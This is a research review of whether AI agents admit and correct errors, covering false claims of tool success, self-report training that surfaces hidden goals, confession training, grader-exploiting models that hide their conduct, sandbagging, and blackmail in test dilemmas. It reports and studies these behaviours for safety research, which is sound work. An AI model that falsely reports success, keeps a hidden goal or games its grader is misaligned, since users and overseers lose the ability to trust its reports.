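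The study can't show whether the training made agents more honest. In some training tasks, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues blocked every route to a solution, so the agent should have stopped and passed the problem on. But they didn't reward agents for stopping correctly, partly because they worried that doing so would teach them to stop too soon.

### False claims of success after recovery training

Of these recovery studies, *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring false action claims. The researchers fine-tuned four models on more than 50,000 conversations in which GPT-5 had written recoveries from tool failures. When the trained agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the recovery listed for it.

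The table shows how often each agent falsely claimed success after a failure, calculated from the paper's safety score. The second column is for models trained only on successful tool use.

| Model | Untrained | Successful runs only | PALADIN without lookup | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 35% | 43% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71% | 32% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 43% | 32% | 31% | 5% |
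| AM-Thinking V1 | 40% | 19% | 27% | 11% |

The full system greatly reduced false claims in all four models. But without the lookup, training on recoveries did no better than training on successful runs, except for a one-point difference in Qwen. The change in the models themselves may therefore have come more from practice with tools than with correction. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the answers, so the results depend heavily on one model.

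Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN generalises to unseen errors, but most of the figures they give for this match their main results to the first decimal place, so the figures provide little separate evidence of transfer.

A later test found no overall benefit with unfamiliar tools. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with PALADIN and measured how often it chose a wrong or non-existent tool. The training lowered this rate from 22.7% to 15.4% with the original tools, but raised it from 50.4% to 54.6% when they replaced the right tool with an equivalent one under another name. Averaged over six versions of the tools, the overall error rate was 42.2% with PALADIN and 41.4% without it.

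Qi and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to call particular tools by name even when given no list of tools, a tendency that training strengthened. Their experiment measured only the choice of tools and arguments, so PALADIN could still have reduced false claims about what the agent did.

### Why mathematical correction might or might not carry over

The argument for transfer is that a model trained to check its work in one domain may also check it in another. Tsui's fine-tuning on mostly non-mathematical corrections made Llama much more likely to recheck a mathematical answer, and training on mathematical corrections could similarly make a model more likely to check its actions. Some habits of tool use do transfer from mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained to use a code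 interpreter only on mathematics also used it effectively on other kinds of reasoning.

But checking a mathematical answer usually means working it out again, which requires no outside information. The model earns the full reward if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one without mentioning the error, as Chen and colleagues often saw models do in *The Self-Correction Illusion*.

In the case of the cancelled booking, the model has to read the log, see that the call was rejected and tell the user, but it doesn't have to work anything out again.

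Writing code may be more like taking actions than doing mathematics is, at least when the model runs its program during training and reads the result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a task that involved moving files, the recovery-trained model searched for a file before trying again. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning invented a command parameter instead of checking where the file was. The habit of checking could carry over from code, but the recovery-trained model had learned from failed tool calls, so the example doesn't show that training on code alone would produce the same behaviour.

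Mathematics training also gives a model little practice at declining, because nearly every problem has an answer. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a model specialised in mathematical proofs that had largely stopped using tools. Training it to use tools with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, also restored its ability to call unrelated tools such as weather services and databases. It did not restore the ability to decline when no tool fitted the request. According to the paper, this is likely because every training example used a tool.

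### Do models learn to claim success?

A rival explanation is that agents learn to make false claims, rather than failing to correct them, because training rewards apparent success. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and the tool rejected the call. One agent apologised for the error, while the other said it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission, delivered the clips and received full reward, because the automatic scorer checked only the delivery, not what the agent had told the user.

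That reward is the same whether or not an agent's claims are true, so it doesn't favour false ones. A score can teach agents to claim success only if it depends on what they write. A grader that reads a confident closing message but can't see what happened would have this effect. So would the word-matching score in Gurram's experiment, which gave high marks to fabricated results. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues (2026) suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what graders appear to reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

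Yin and colleagues' results fit this explanation only partly. The versions trained with and without reasoning had the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain why one invented tools so much more often. The explanation fits the mathematics result better, because a scorer that rewards only right answers gives a model no reason to admit that it can't answer. The model may carry the habit of always answering into tasks where the tool is missing.

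If that is what happens, correction training with the same kind of reward won't help much. SCoRe gives a large bonus for fixing a wrong answer but nothing for admitting the first one was wrong. Adding unanswerable problems to the training set would help only if the reward function also rewarded the model for saying it couldn't solve them.

Yin and colleagues' second remedy, rewarding honesty directly, had some effect. They trained the model to prefer admitting that a tool was missing over inventing one, and to prefer a correct call over a refusal when the tool was present. When no tool was available, the rate of invented tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. They call this trade-off fundamental, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one training method and one model.

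Another possibility is to train agents to state whether a tool call succeeded, as Sethi and colleagues propose. They required this statement in their prompt, and the requirement also reduced dishonest answers under the standard prompts of three agent frameworks. For many calls, a program could check the statement against the log, so developers could reward accurate reports of failure automatically, as they do correct answers in mathematics.

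## From admitting factual mistakes to admitting misconduct

Suppose again that an agent has told a user it cancelled a booking when it did not. It might retract the claim unprompted, or only when the user asks, "Did you really cancel it?" Admitting the falsehood when asked is much easier, because the question prompts a check and identifies the doubtful claim. The agent only has to recognise that the claim is false and be willing to say so. Yang and Jia's models, for example, retracted few of the wrong answers that they contradicted in response to separate questions.

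A high admission rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would correct itself unprompted. But correcting itself also requires a willingness to admit errors, and there is evidence that this willingness can transfer from admitting wrong answers on school questions to admitting a concealed goal.

### From school questions to a hidden goal

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) call their method self-report fine-tuning. They had GPT-4.1 generate 385 school-level questions and used each one in two short dialogues, for a total of 770. In one dialogue, the user asks for the term for the death of cells due to injury or disease, and the assistant correctly answers "necrosis". When the user asks whether that was true, the assistant says yes. In the paired dialogue, the assistant answers "apoptosis" and then admits that this was false.

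Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so the model learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. On new questions, it gave false answers 39% of the time. When the researchers put a right or wrong answer into the assistant's turn and asked the model whether the answer was true, it was correct 96% of the time.

They then gave the model long tasks, such as tutoring a user or arranging travel, along with a second goal and instructions to keep that goal secret. For comparison, it also did the tasks without a second goal. Afterwards, they asked it two multiple-choice questions on each of four topics. The table shows F1 scores for detecting a hidden goal from the model's answers. Half the runs had a hidden goal, so a model that always answered yes would score 0.67.

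| Topic of the question | Before training | After training | Trained model, asked about the untrained model's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a secret goal | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.90 and 0.93 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03 and 0.13 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.86 and 0.81 |
| Compliance with its rules | 0.13 and 0.02 | 0.89 and 0.81 | 0.87 and 0.70 |
| Harm | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.55 | 0.22 and 0.51 |

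On the most direct question, the untrained model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and claimed a secret goal in at most 1% of cases where it had none. The questions about harm were the least effective. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the goals were not obviously harmful, and that earlier training had made the model reluctant to describe itself as harmful.

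The trained model also revealed what the goal was. Li and colleagues split each goal into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of ten questionings. They recovered 28% to 100% of the details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the untrained model. In three of the four tasks, the result held even when the instructions gave the model a harmless cover story. But when they dropped the opening multiple-choice question and asked openly about the goal, the model more often denied it or refused to answer.

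### What the training examples needed

Li and colleagues varied the training data to find out what the transfer depended on. In one variation, they trained the model only on the admissions. The false answers stayed in the dialogues, but the model no longer learned to produce them, so they counted as supplied errors. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details of the hidden goal on any of them.

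This resembles the failure of synthetic error injection, but the cause must be different, because GPT-4.1 already recognised the supplied errors. It judged whether an answer in its turn was true with 99% accuracy, so training only on the admissions taught it almost nothing. Training only on the false answers cut that accuracy to 72%, where chance is 50%. A model trained on both turns was therefore learning to admit falsehoods while the false answers made it worse at recognising them. Li and colleagues suggest that this conflict produced larger changes in the model, which then spread further.

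If they are right, the errors have to be the model's own, in the sense that training had taught GPT-4.1 to give false answers to easy questions it could answer correctly. That is closer to lying than to making a mistake. The experiment shows that practice in admitting known falsehoods can transfer, but it is weaker evidence about errors the model makes in good faith.

The next variation tested good-faith errors. Li and colleagues picked very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer, which it presumably believed. When the admissions in the dialogues followed the answer key, the model learned to call its usual answer false and the correct one true. When they followed the model's belief, it learned the reverse.

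Training on the accurate admissions produced almost no transfer, while training on the inaccurate ones restored much but not all of it. The model became more candid about hidden goals by learning to make statements that were factually wrong but matched what it believed. This fits Yang and Jia's finding that a model retracts an answer when it doesn't believe the answer.

Li and colleagues' result could be a problem for correction training in mathematics. An automatic checker marks an answer wrong whether or not the model believes it, so a model may learn to write "that was wrong" about answers it still takes to be right. If the result holds in this setting, such practice would do little for the model's honesty elsewhere. But their dialogues contained only verdicts without reasoning. A model that works through a correction may change its mind along the way, and its admission would then match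 its belief.

Training a model on false conclusions also does little by itself to make it less honest elsewhere. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, had a model guess the gender of bloggers from their writing, then trained it on its own reasoning. Whether the conclusions were right or wrong made almost no difference to its honesty on unrelated tests. Training on conclusions that mostly contradicted what a probe could read from the model's activations had a slightly larger but still weak effect.

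Transfer also depended on accuracy in the easy dialogues, and it fell when Li and colleagues reversed 10% of the admissions at random. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data did not reduce transfer, and it raised the share of details recovered.

They also added instructions to the training dialogues. An instruction to admit factual mistakes reduced transfer, and on two tasks the model then revealed nothing about the hidden goal. The model could probably produce the admissions by following the instruction, so training changed its general behaviour less. A broader description of an assistant that values honesty above all else increased the details recovered on two tasks.

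### Honesty or disobedience?

The model did not need to remember or understand its own conduct to pass this test, because the hidden goal was in its prompt. As the last column of the table shows, the trained model did nearly as well on most tasks when it answered questions about what the untrained GPT-4.1 had done. The scoring also depended on whether the instructions contained a hidden goal, not on whether the model achieved it, which it did in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. An agent asked whether it cancelled a booking must report what happened, which may differ from what its instructions asked for.

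The trained model may also have admitted its goal because training made it less obedient. Its instructions told it to keep the goal secret, so it could answer honestly only by disobeying them. Li and colleagues tested obedience separately, with 247 cases in which a user's request conflicted with the system instructions. The untrained model followed the system instructions in 72% of cases and the trained model in 61%. The researchers traced the drop to the training on false answers and concluded that weaker obedience probably contributed to the admissions but was unlikely to be the main cause.

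This complicates the comparison between the model's own errors and those supplied to it. Removing the training on false answers also removed the loss of obedience, so either change could explain why the model stopped revealing its goals. Questioning a model trained only on the false answers would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment on belief is better evidence that honesty played a part. One set of dialogues produced far more transfer than the other, although both contained the same answers and differed only in the verdicts. Any loss of obedience from learning the answers should therefore have been about the same for both sets.

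After self-report fine-tuning, the model achieved its hidden goals about as often as before, and a monitoring model that read the transcripts still missed most of them. The training would help a user only if they asked the model about hidden goals.

### Behaviour that is not in the prompt

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to goals a model acquired in training, which it cannot simply read from its context. Other researchers have studied such cases by directly training models to self-report, without starting from factual mistakes.

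In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of a model different habits, then trained one small set of added weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own habits. They attached an adapter to a model that had learned to exploit the biases of an automatic scorer and to hide this. The model admitted 16 of its 52 habits, up from 2 without the adapter. It never said that it was trying to please the scorer, which was the aim behind all these habits.

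More varied training helped mainly with familiar kinds of habit. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of training categories from one to seven, a 14-billion-parameter model's rate of correct reports rose from 20.5% to 64.4% on new habits from the same collection. On a separate collection, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

The adapter also made models confess to behaviours they did not have. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested the method on seven hidden behaviours and found success rates from near-perfect to zero. Where the method failed, more than 95% of the models' reports described the wrong behaviour, so the adapter had taught the models to confess but not to identify their own behaviour.

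Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, had better results with a similar set of additional weights, switched on after a response so that the model reviews it. They tested it on the same kind of scorer-exploiting model, whose training had made it deny this behaviour. Before the review training, the model never admitted exploiting the scorer. Afterwards, it flagged 96.6% of the responses in which it had done so and correctly passed 95.3% of the clean ones. Some of the flagged responses must have looked suspicious on the surface, because an ordinary Llama model with no knowledge of the scorer's biases flagged 46.1%.

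Dietz and colleagues compared review training on the model's own responses with training on responses from the ordinary Llama model, and both reached 96.0% accuracy overall. This may not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that supplied errors don't work, because the two Llama models are close relatives and the two training sets covered different topics. The scorer-exploiting model also denied its conduct before training, so even another model's responses may have given it something to unlearn, whereas GPT-4.1 was already honest about the supplied false answers.

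### Confessions outside the training tasks

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of transfer across several kinds of misconduct. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after its answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it had followed each one. They rewarded the report only for honesty. They then tested the model on tasks outside that training, designed to provoke it into scheming, exploiting a flawed test, breaking instructions or making up facts.

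Averaged over these tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it doesn't show how likely the model was to confess after breaking an instruction. If the model had broken instructions in half of its responses, it would have failed to confess in about 9% of those, but if it had broken them in only a tenth, the rate would have been 44%. OpenAI does describe confession as very likely when the model has done something wrong.

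The 4.4% figure also doesn't show how much the training helped. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after a newer version of the training. After training, the model was much more likely to admit misbehavior and count it as a failure, where before it had often said it was unsure. Its reports changed little when it had not misbehaved. But on one test, where the model had a reason to underperform on purpose, its confessions appeared to get worse, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to avoid a high score.

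OpenAI found that when confessions failed, the model had usually misunderstood the instructions or not detected its mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise report that the model confessed less reliably to confusion than to intentional misconduct. A model that does not detect that a fact is invented has no basis for reporting it as a failure, even if it reliably confesses the errors it does detect. Asking it to go through its instructions one by one prompts a check, but that check can also be wrong.

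### Ethics training that carried over

Training can teach a model to avoid misconduct in new situations without teaching it to admit misconduct there, or the reverse. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether models avoid misconduct, but it compared training data by how well its effects generalized to new situations. The study placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime.

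| Training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Refusing temptations much like those in the test | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

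Examples of the right choice did little unless they also explained why it was right. The advice examples resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, but they worked as well as the largest set of near-copies. They also produced the best overall result in a broader assessment of misconduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Harmful choices rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

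In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about that statement and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Gains like this persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that a model might learn more from explanations of why a user needs to hear about an error than from thousands of admissions without explanations. Nobody has tested this for self-correction. A model could learn the reasons and still miss its errors, because this training gives it no practice at finding them.

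### Willing to admit but unable to notice

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on noticing. The researchers collected statements in which models contradicted what they had said when asked neutrally, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The researchers trained on half the types of lie and tested on the others. The score is the probability that the model rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful answer, so guessing would score 0.5.

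On the types of lie in the training data, the detection score rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Using more varied lies in training did not help. The lies were the models' own, so training on a model's own errors is not enough to make detection transfer. However, the labels were uncertain, and about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

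A model may be unable to admit some lies because it lacks information about what influenced its answer. Hopkins and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which a star marked the right option, then put the star on a wrong one. A model would choose the starred option and explain its choice with facts about the subject, never mentioning the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model isn't hiding anything, and training it to be candid wouldn't help. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked about themselves. The largest model tested scored 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning, so weak detection may be less of a problem in stronger models.

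Dietz and colleagues found much better transfer between kinds of misconduct. Reviews by their 14-billion-parameter model were 90.6% accurate on kinds absent from training, compared with 93.9% on familiar kinds. Their models wrote a full review and were told which kind of problem to look for, while Hopkins and colleagues' models gave a one-letter verdict. These differences in setup may explain some of the difference in transfer.

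But reviews were very poor at catching one kind of misconduct, made-up statistics, unless the training had covered it. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model usually has some internal record of flattering a user or exploiting a scorer, but may invent a number without representing it as false. The failures that OpenAI's models didn't confess have much the same explanation.

Willingness to admit errors can therefore transfer to more situations than the ability to notice them. If an agent has read that its booking request was rejected, it knows enough to answer honestly, and training on quite different admissions might make it do so. But an agent that has unknowingly added up only half of a sales table believes its total, so it can honestly tell a user who asks that the figure is right.

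## How often reflection changes the final answer

When a reasoning model writes "Wait" and rechecks its work, it may be catching an error, or it may only have learned to write the words that usually accompany a correction. Comparing the model's answers before and after each recheck helps distinguish the two.

### Labelling each change of answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a language model read reasoning traces line by line and pick out every candidate answer. A candidate answer is any line that answers the question or is one trivial step from answering it. People who checked 426 of these candidates judged about 94% of them correct. A program then marked each candidate right or wrong. Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection.

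Suppose a model has to count the three-digit numbers divisible by 7. The right answer is 128, and the trace might run like this:

| Step in the trace | Candidate | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| The multiples run from 7 × 15 to 7 × 142, and 142 − 15 = 127 | 127 | None (first answer) |
| Let me check: 142 − 15 is 127 | 127 | Confirms a wrong answer |
| Wait, both ends count, so add two | 129 | Swaps one wrong answer for another |
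| No, only one of them was missing | 128 | Repairs the answer |
| 7 × 142 is 994, so the last multiple is right | 128 | Confirms a right answer |

If the model had then gone back to 127, it would have changed a right answer to a wrong one, which is the remaining type of transition. Two of the four transitions in this trace are confirmations and only one is a repair. A repair rate would still count the whole trace as a repair, because it began with a wrong answer and ended with a right one.

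### Eight reasoning models on mathematics

Kang and colleagues applied this method to eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 traces from each. More than 90% of the transitions were confirmations, and repairs usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

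The table averages the published scores over the eight models. The last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong, so it shows the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, as a fraction of the first answers that were wrong.

| Test | Candidates per trace | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
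|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.4 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 4.6 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.8 | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 5.6 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

The models stated more candidate answers on MATH-500, the easiest test, than on the two much harder AIME sets. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. That is true of the number of re-checks but not of their total length, since all eight models wrote more text after the first answer on both AIME sets than on MATH-500. The frequent re-checks on MATH-500 also seem to have helped more than those on the other tests.

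The 42% figure is probably too high. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, the trace appears to contain a wrong first answer that was later corrected. Only about 9% of first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so a few such mistakes would noticeably raise the figure. However, stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found a candidate answer lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 97.4% to 94.4%, so at least some of the gain from further reasoning is real.

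### Training on more reflection

Training on traces that contain more reflection could improve a model's ability to correct its answers, or only improve its first answers. To test this, Kang and colleagues collected traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace at one of its first six candidate answers and had the model that wrote it finish from there. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the completed traces, keeping the total amount of text the same for each cut-off point.

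When the traces came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on six candidate answers per trace scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which reflection contributed 1.15. The models had learned to write thousands of extra tokens after the first answer, but those tokens had little effect on their scores.

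This experiment gave the models little training in correcting wrong answers. Every shortened trace still ended in the right answer, even when cut at the first candidate answer, so most of the added reflection must have confirmed an answer that was already right. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on about 6,000 problems, each with one trace that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of traces with corrections in the training data from 0% to 100%.

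Whether the models trained without repairs or on repairs alone made no consistent difference to how often they replaced a wrong candidate with a right one. When Llama's current candidate was wrong, its next candidate was right 5.0% of the time after training without repairs and 5.3% after training on repairs alone. For Qwen, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. Kumar and colleagues also found that imitating corrections did little to help a model correct its own mistakes.

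Reinforcement learning also improved accuracy mainly by improving first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two MiroMind models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Because fewer first answers were wrong after training, this nearly unchanged contribution still meant that the models corrected a somewhat larger share of their errors.

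### Changes of strategy

A model can also change its method before stating an answer. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such changes during training. They counted a change only if the trace contained an explicit cue, such as "hold on", and the model then materially revised its plan, for example by rejecting a candidate or switching methods. GPT-4o labelled the traces and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 examples.

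Their definition of a genuine "Aha!" moment is stricter. It applies to a problem at a particular checkpoint, a saved version of the model from partway through training, and has three conditions:

- At every earlier checkpoint, the model rarely or never solved the problem.
- At those checkpoints, its traces rarely or never contained a shift.
- At the current checkpoint, traces with a shift are right more often than the model's traces on that problem overall.

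d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. They tested it every 50 steps, at 20 checkpoints in all, and did the same at 10 checkpoints for two larger models on mathematics alone. Of more than a million traces, 6.31% contained a shift. Events that met all three conditions covered 1.79% of samples.

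Over the three domains, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift in reasoning and 16.44% of those without. Most of this gap arose because more than 80% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing with or without them. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and comparing traces on the same problem reduced that gap to about 8 points. In crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often, but the difference was not significant after controlling for the problem. Shifts did not become reliably helpful at any stage of training.

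The remaining gap in mathematics doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model in trouble is more likely both to change its plan and to fail. *AbductionBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks that require inferring an explanation from evidence, where backtracking and expressions of uncertainty around the middle of a trace were more common when the answer was wrong. Neither comparison shows what the model would have answered without the change of plan.

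d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also triggered reconsideration themselves, by running the model again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider" and an instruction to think step by step. The table gives repair and harmful revision rates calculated from their counts.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | 40.6% |
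| Qwen2.5 1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 7% | 62% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 34% | 17% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 22% | 37% | 40.0% |

The small Qwen model gained 8.4 points in mathematics only because two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. It was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. The experiment had no second run without the cue, so some of the change may come from simply trying again.

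Cued reconsideration helped more when the model was uncertain. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. In a follow-up on mathematics with three cues, a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy multiplied the odds of a right answer after the cue by 2.2 to 2.5, controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was right. Shifts the model made unprompted did not become reliably helpful at high entropy. A model may therefore have a usable signal that its answer is doubtful without using it to trigger reconsideration.

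These models had only a short period of reinforcement learning, so their low rate of shifts is weak evidence about models trained at length to reason. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found that shifts were rare and associated with lower accuracy on MATH-500. But its accuracy without a shift was only about 54%, while a later version scored 98.4% on the same benchmark in Kang and colleagues' study. A gap that large suggests a problem with d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's setup, such as a length limit that cut answers off.

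### Puzzles unlike the usual training tasks

In mathematics, reflection must often confirm the first answer because most first answers are right. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 400 rebus puzzles, which convey a word or phrase through pictures and the arrangement of letters or characters. One shows the letters M and A inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first read it as something like "man-in-the-moon", then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully" and arrived at "M, A in E", or Maine.

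Such repairs were uncommon. Guo and colleagues compared the first answer that each model clearly preferred with its final answer. The table shows four of the eleven models and the total for all eleven.

| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 23 of 101 | 6 of 101 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 18 of 153 | 9 of 169 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 14 of 216 | 2 of 37 |
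| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 9 of 230 | 3 of 27 |
| All eleven | 32.3% | 115 of 1,560 (7.4%) | 33 of 744 (4.4%) |

About two-thirds of the first answers were wrong, and the models corrected only one in fourteen of those. The comparison covers just over half of all attempts, because many traces did not contain both a clear first preference and a final answer. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3, also ran with their separate reasoning phase switched off.

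The models often flagged a conflict between an answer and the clues, but between 32.7% and 66.9% of the traces where this happened, depending on the model, contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also produced better interpretations and then dropped them, as Doubao 2.1 Pro did with 653 of its 1,084 improvements. These were not all missed solutions, because an improvement could use the clues better without reaching the right answer.

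Guo and colleagues tested whether earlier reasoning made models more likely to keep a wrong answer. In 60 cases where Qwen 3.7 Plus had found a conflict with its wrong answer, they had it continue with or without its earlier reasoning. Removing that reasoning cut the share of cases in which it kept the wrong answer from 56.7% to 25.0%, but raised the share it got right only from 10.0% to 18.3%, because the model mostly moved to other wrong answers. In a separate test on 100 puzzles, describing the picture's contents raised the accuracy of three models by 10 to 16 points, so part of the difficulty was reading the clues.

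Rebus puzzles led to more substantive revisions than mathematics did in a pilot with ten models. Guo and colleagues found 63 in 120 rebus traces, 38 in 119 AIME traces and 3 in 120 MATH-500 traces. The models that Kang and colleagues tested stated the most candidate answers on MATH-500, where Guo and colleagues found the fewest revisions, so frequent re-checking is a poor guide to how much a model revises.

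### Can a check that changes nothing be useful?

Checking an answer may be worthwhile even when the check finds no error. Suppose a model solves 100 problems, gets 92 right at the first attempt and states six candidate answers for each, making 500 transitions from one candidate to the next. If it corrects all eight errors at the first re-check and never changes a correct answer, the other 492 transitions are confirmations. Repairs are then only 1.6% of transitions, about the share that Kang and colleagues found, even though the model corrected every mistake.

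The final scores show that the models were not perfect checkers. On AIME 2024, about a quarter of first answers were wrong, and reflection brought almost no net improvement. This failure isn't visible in a confirmation rate, which counts re-checks that keep a wrong answer together with those that keep a right one.

Counting from the first stated answer also misses any corrections the model made earlier. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped the links between steps in 1,260 traces from five models on mathematics, science and argumentation. On average, reasoning models checked an intermediate step 19.1 times per trace and the final answer 6.1 times. Where a trace explicitly corrected a step, 64% of the original steps were right, compared with 84% of the replacements. The replacements also fed into a correct final answer more often (20%, compared with 5% for the originals).

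Most checks on intermediate steps still change nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 85% to 95% of such checks in mathematics confirmed the earlier result. The other 5% to 15% corrected something, which is much larger than the share of repairs Kang and colleagues counted after the first answer. If the same range applied to Lee and colleagues' traces, 19 checks per trace would produce between one and three corrections. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different definitions and mostly different models.

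Interrupting a model can also reveal hidden changes. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) made models answer every 512 tokens, whether or not they had stated a candidate answer, and let the original trace continue unaffected. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the answers in traces that were still running improved by 8.5 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of this improvement was ordinary progress through the problem rather than correction.

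Zhou and colleagues also measured how often further reasoning spoils a right answer. They found 379 points at which the smaller model would have answered correctly, and generated four continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the 379 points all four continuations kept the right answer. Reflection that mostly confirms the existing answer is therefore fairly safe when that answer is right, at least on these problems.

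Whether a particular confirmation is empty depends on what the model did during the check. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions, the answer developed as the model reasoned. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes' predictions changed substantially, which suggests that these behaviours usually reflect real uncertainty. However, the results were mixed on whether they occurred at the same point in the trace as the changes in prediction.

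Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models' expressions of doubt also help predict errors. In mathematics and science, 78.1% of the steps that the models commented on favourably were right, compared with 66.2% of those they were unsure about and 45.6% of those they criticised. A remark such as "I'm not sure about this" can therefore be a useful warning even if the model keeps its answer.

Some confirmations seem to involve no real attempt to check. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes traces in which the model states a number before it starts counting. Every later check agrees with that number, even when the methods are supposedly independent, but the trace contains no work that could have contradicted it. By contrast, a model that actually recalculates may repeat its mistake, as Wu and colleagues' models often did. Both cases would count as confirming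 a wrong answer.

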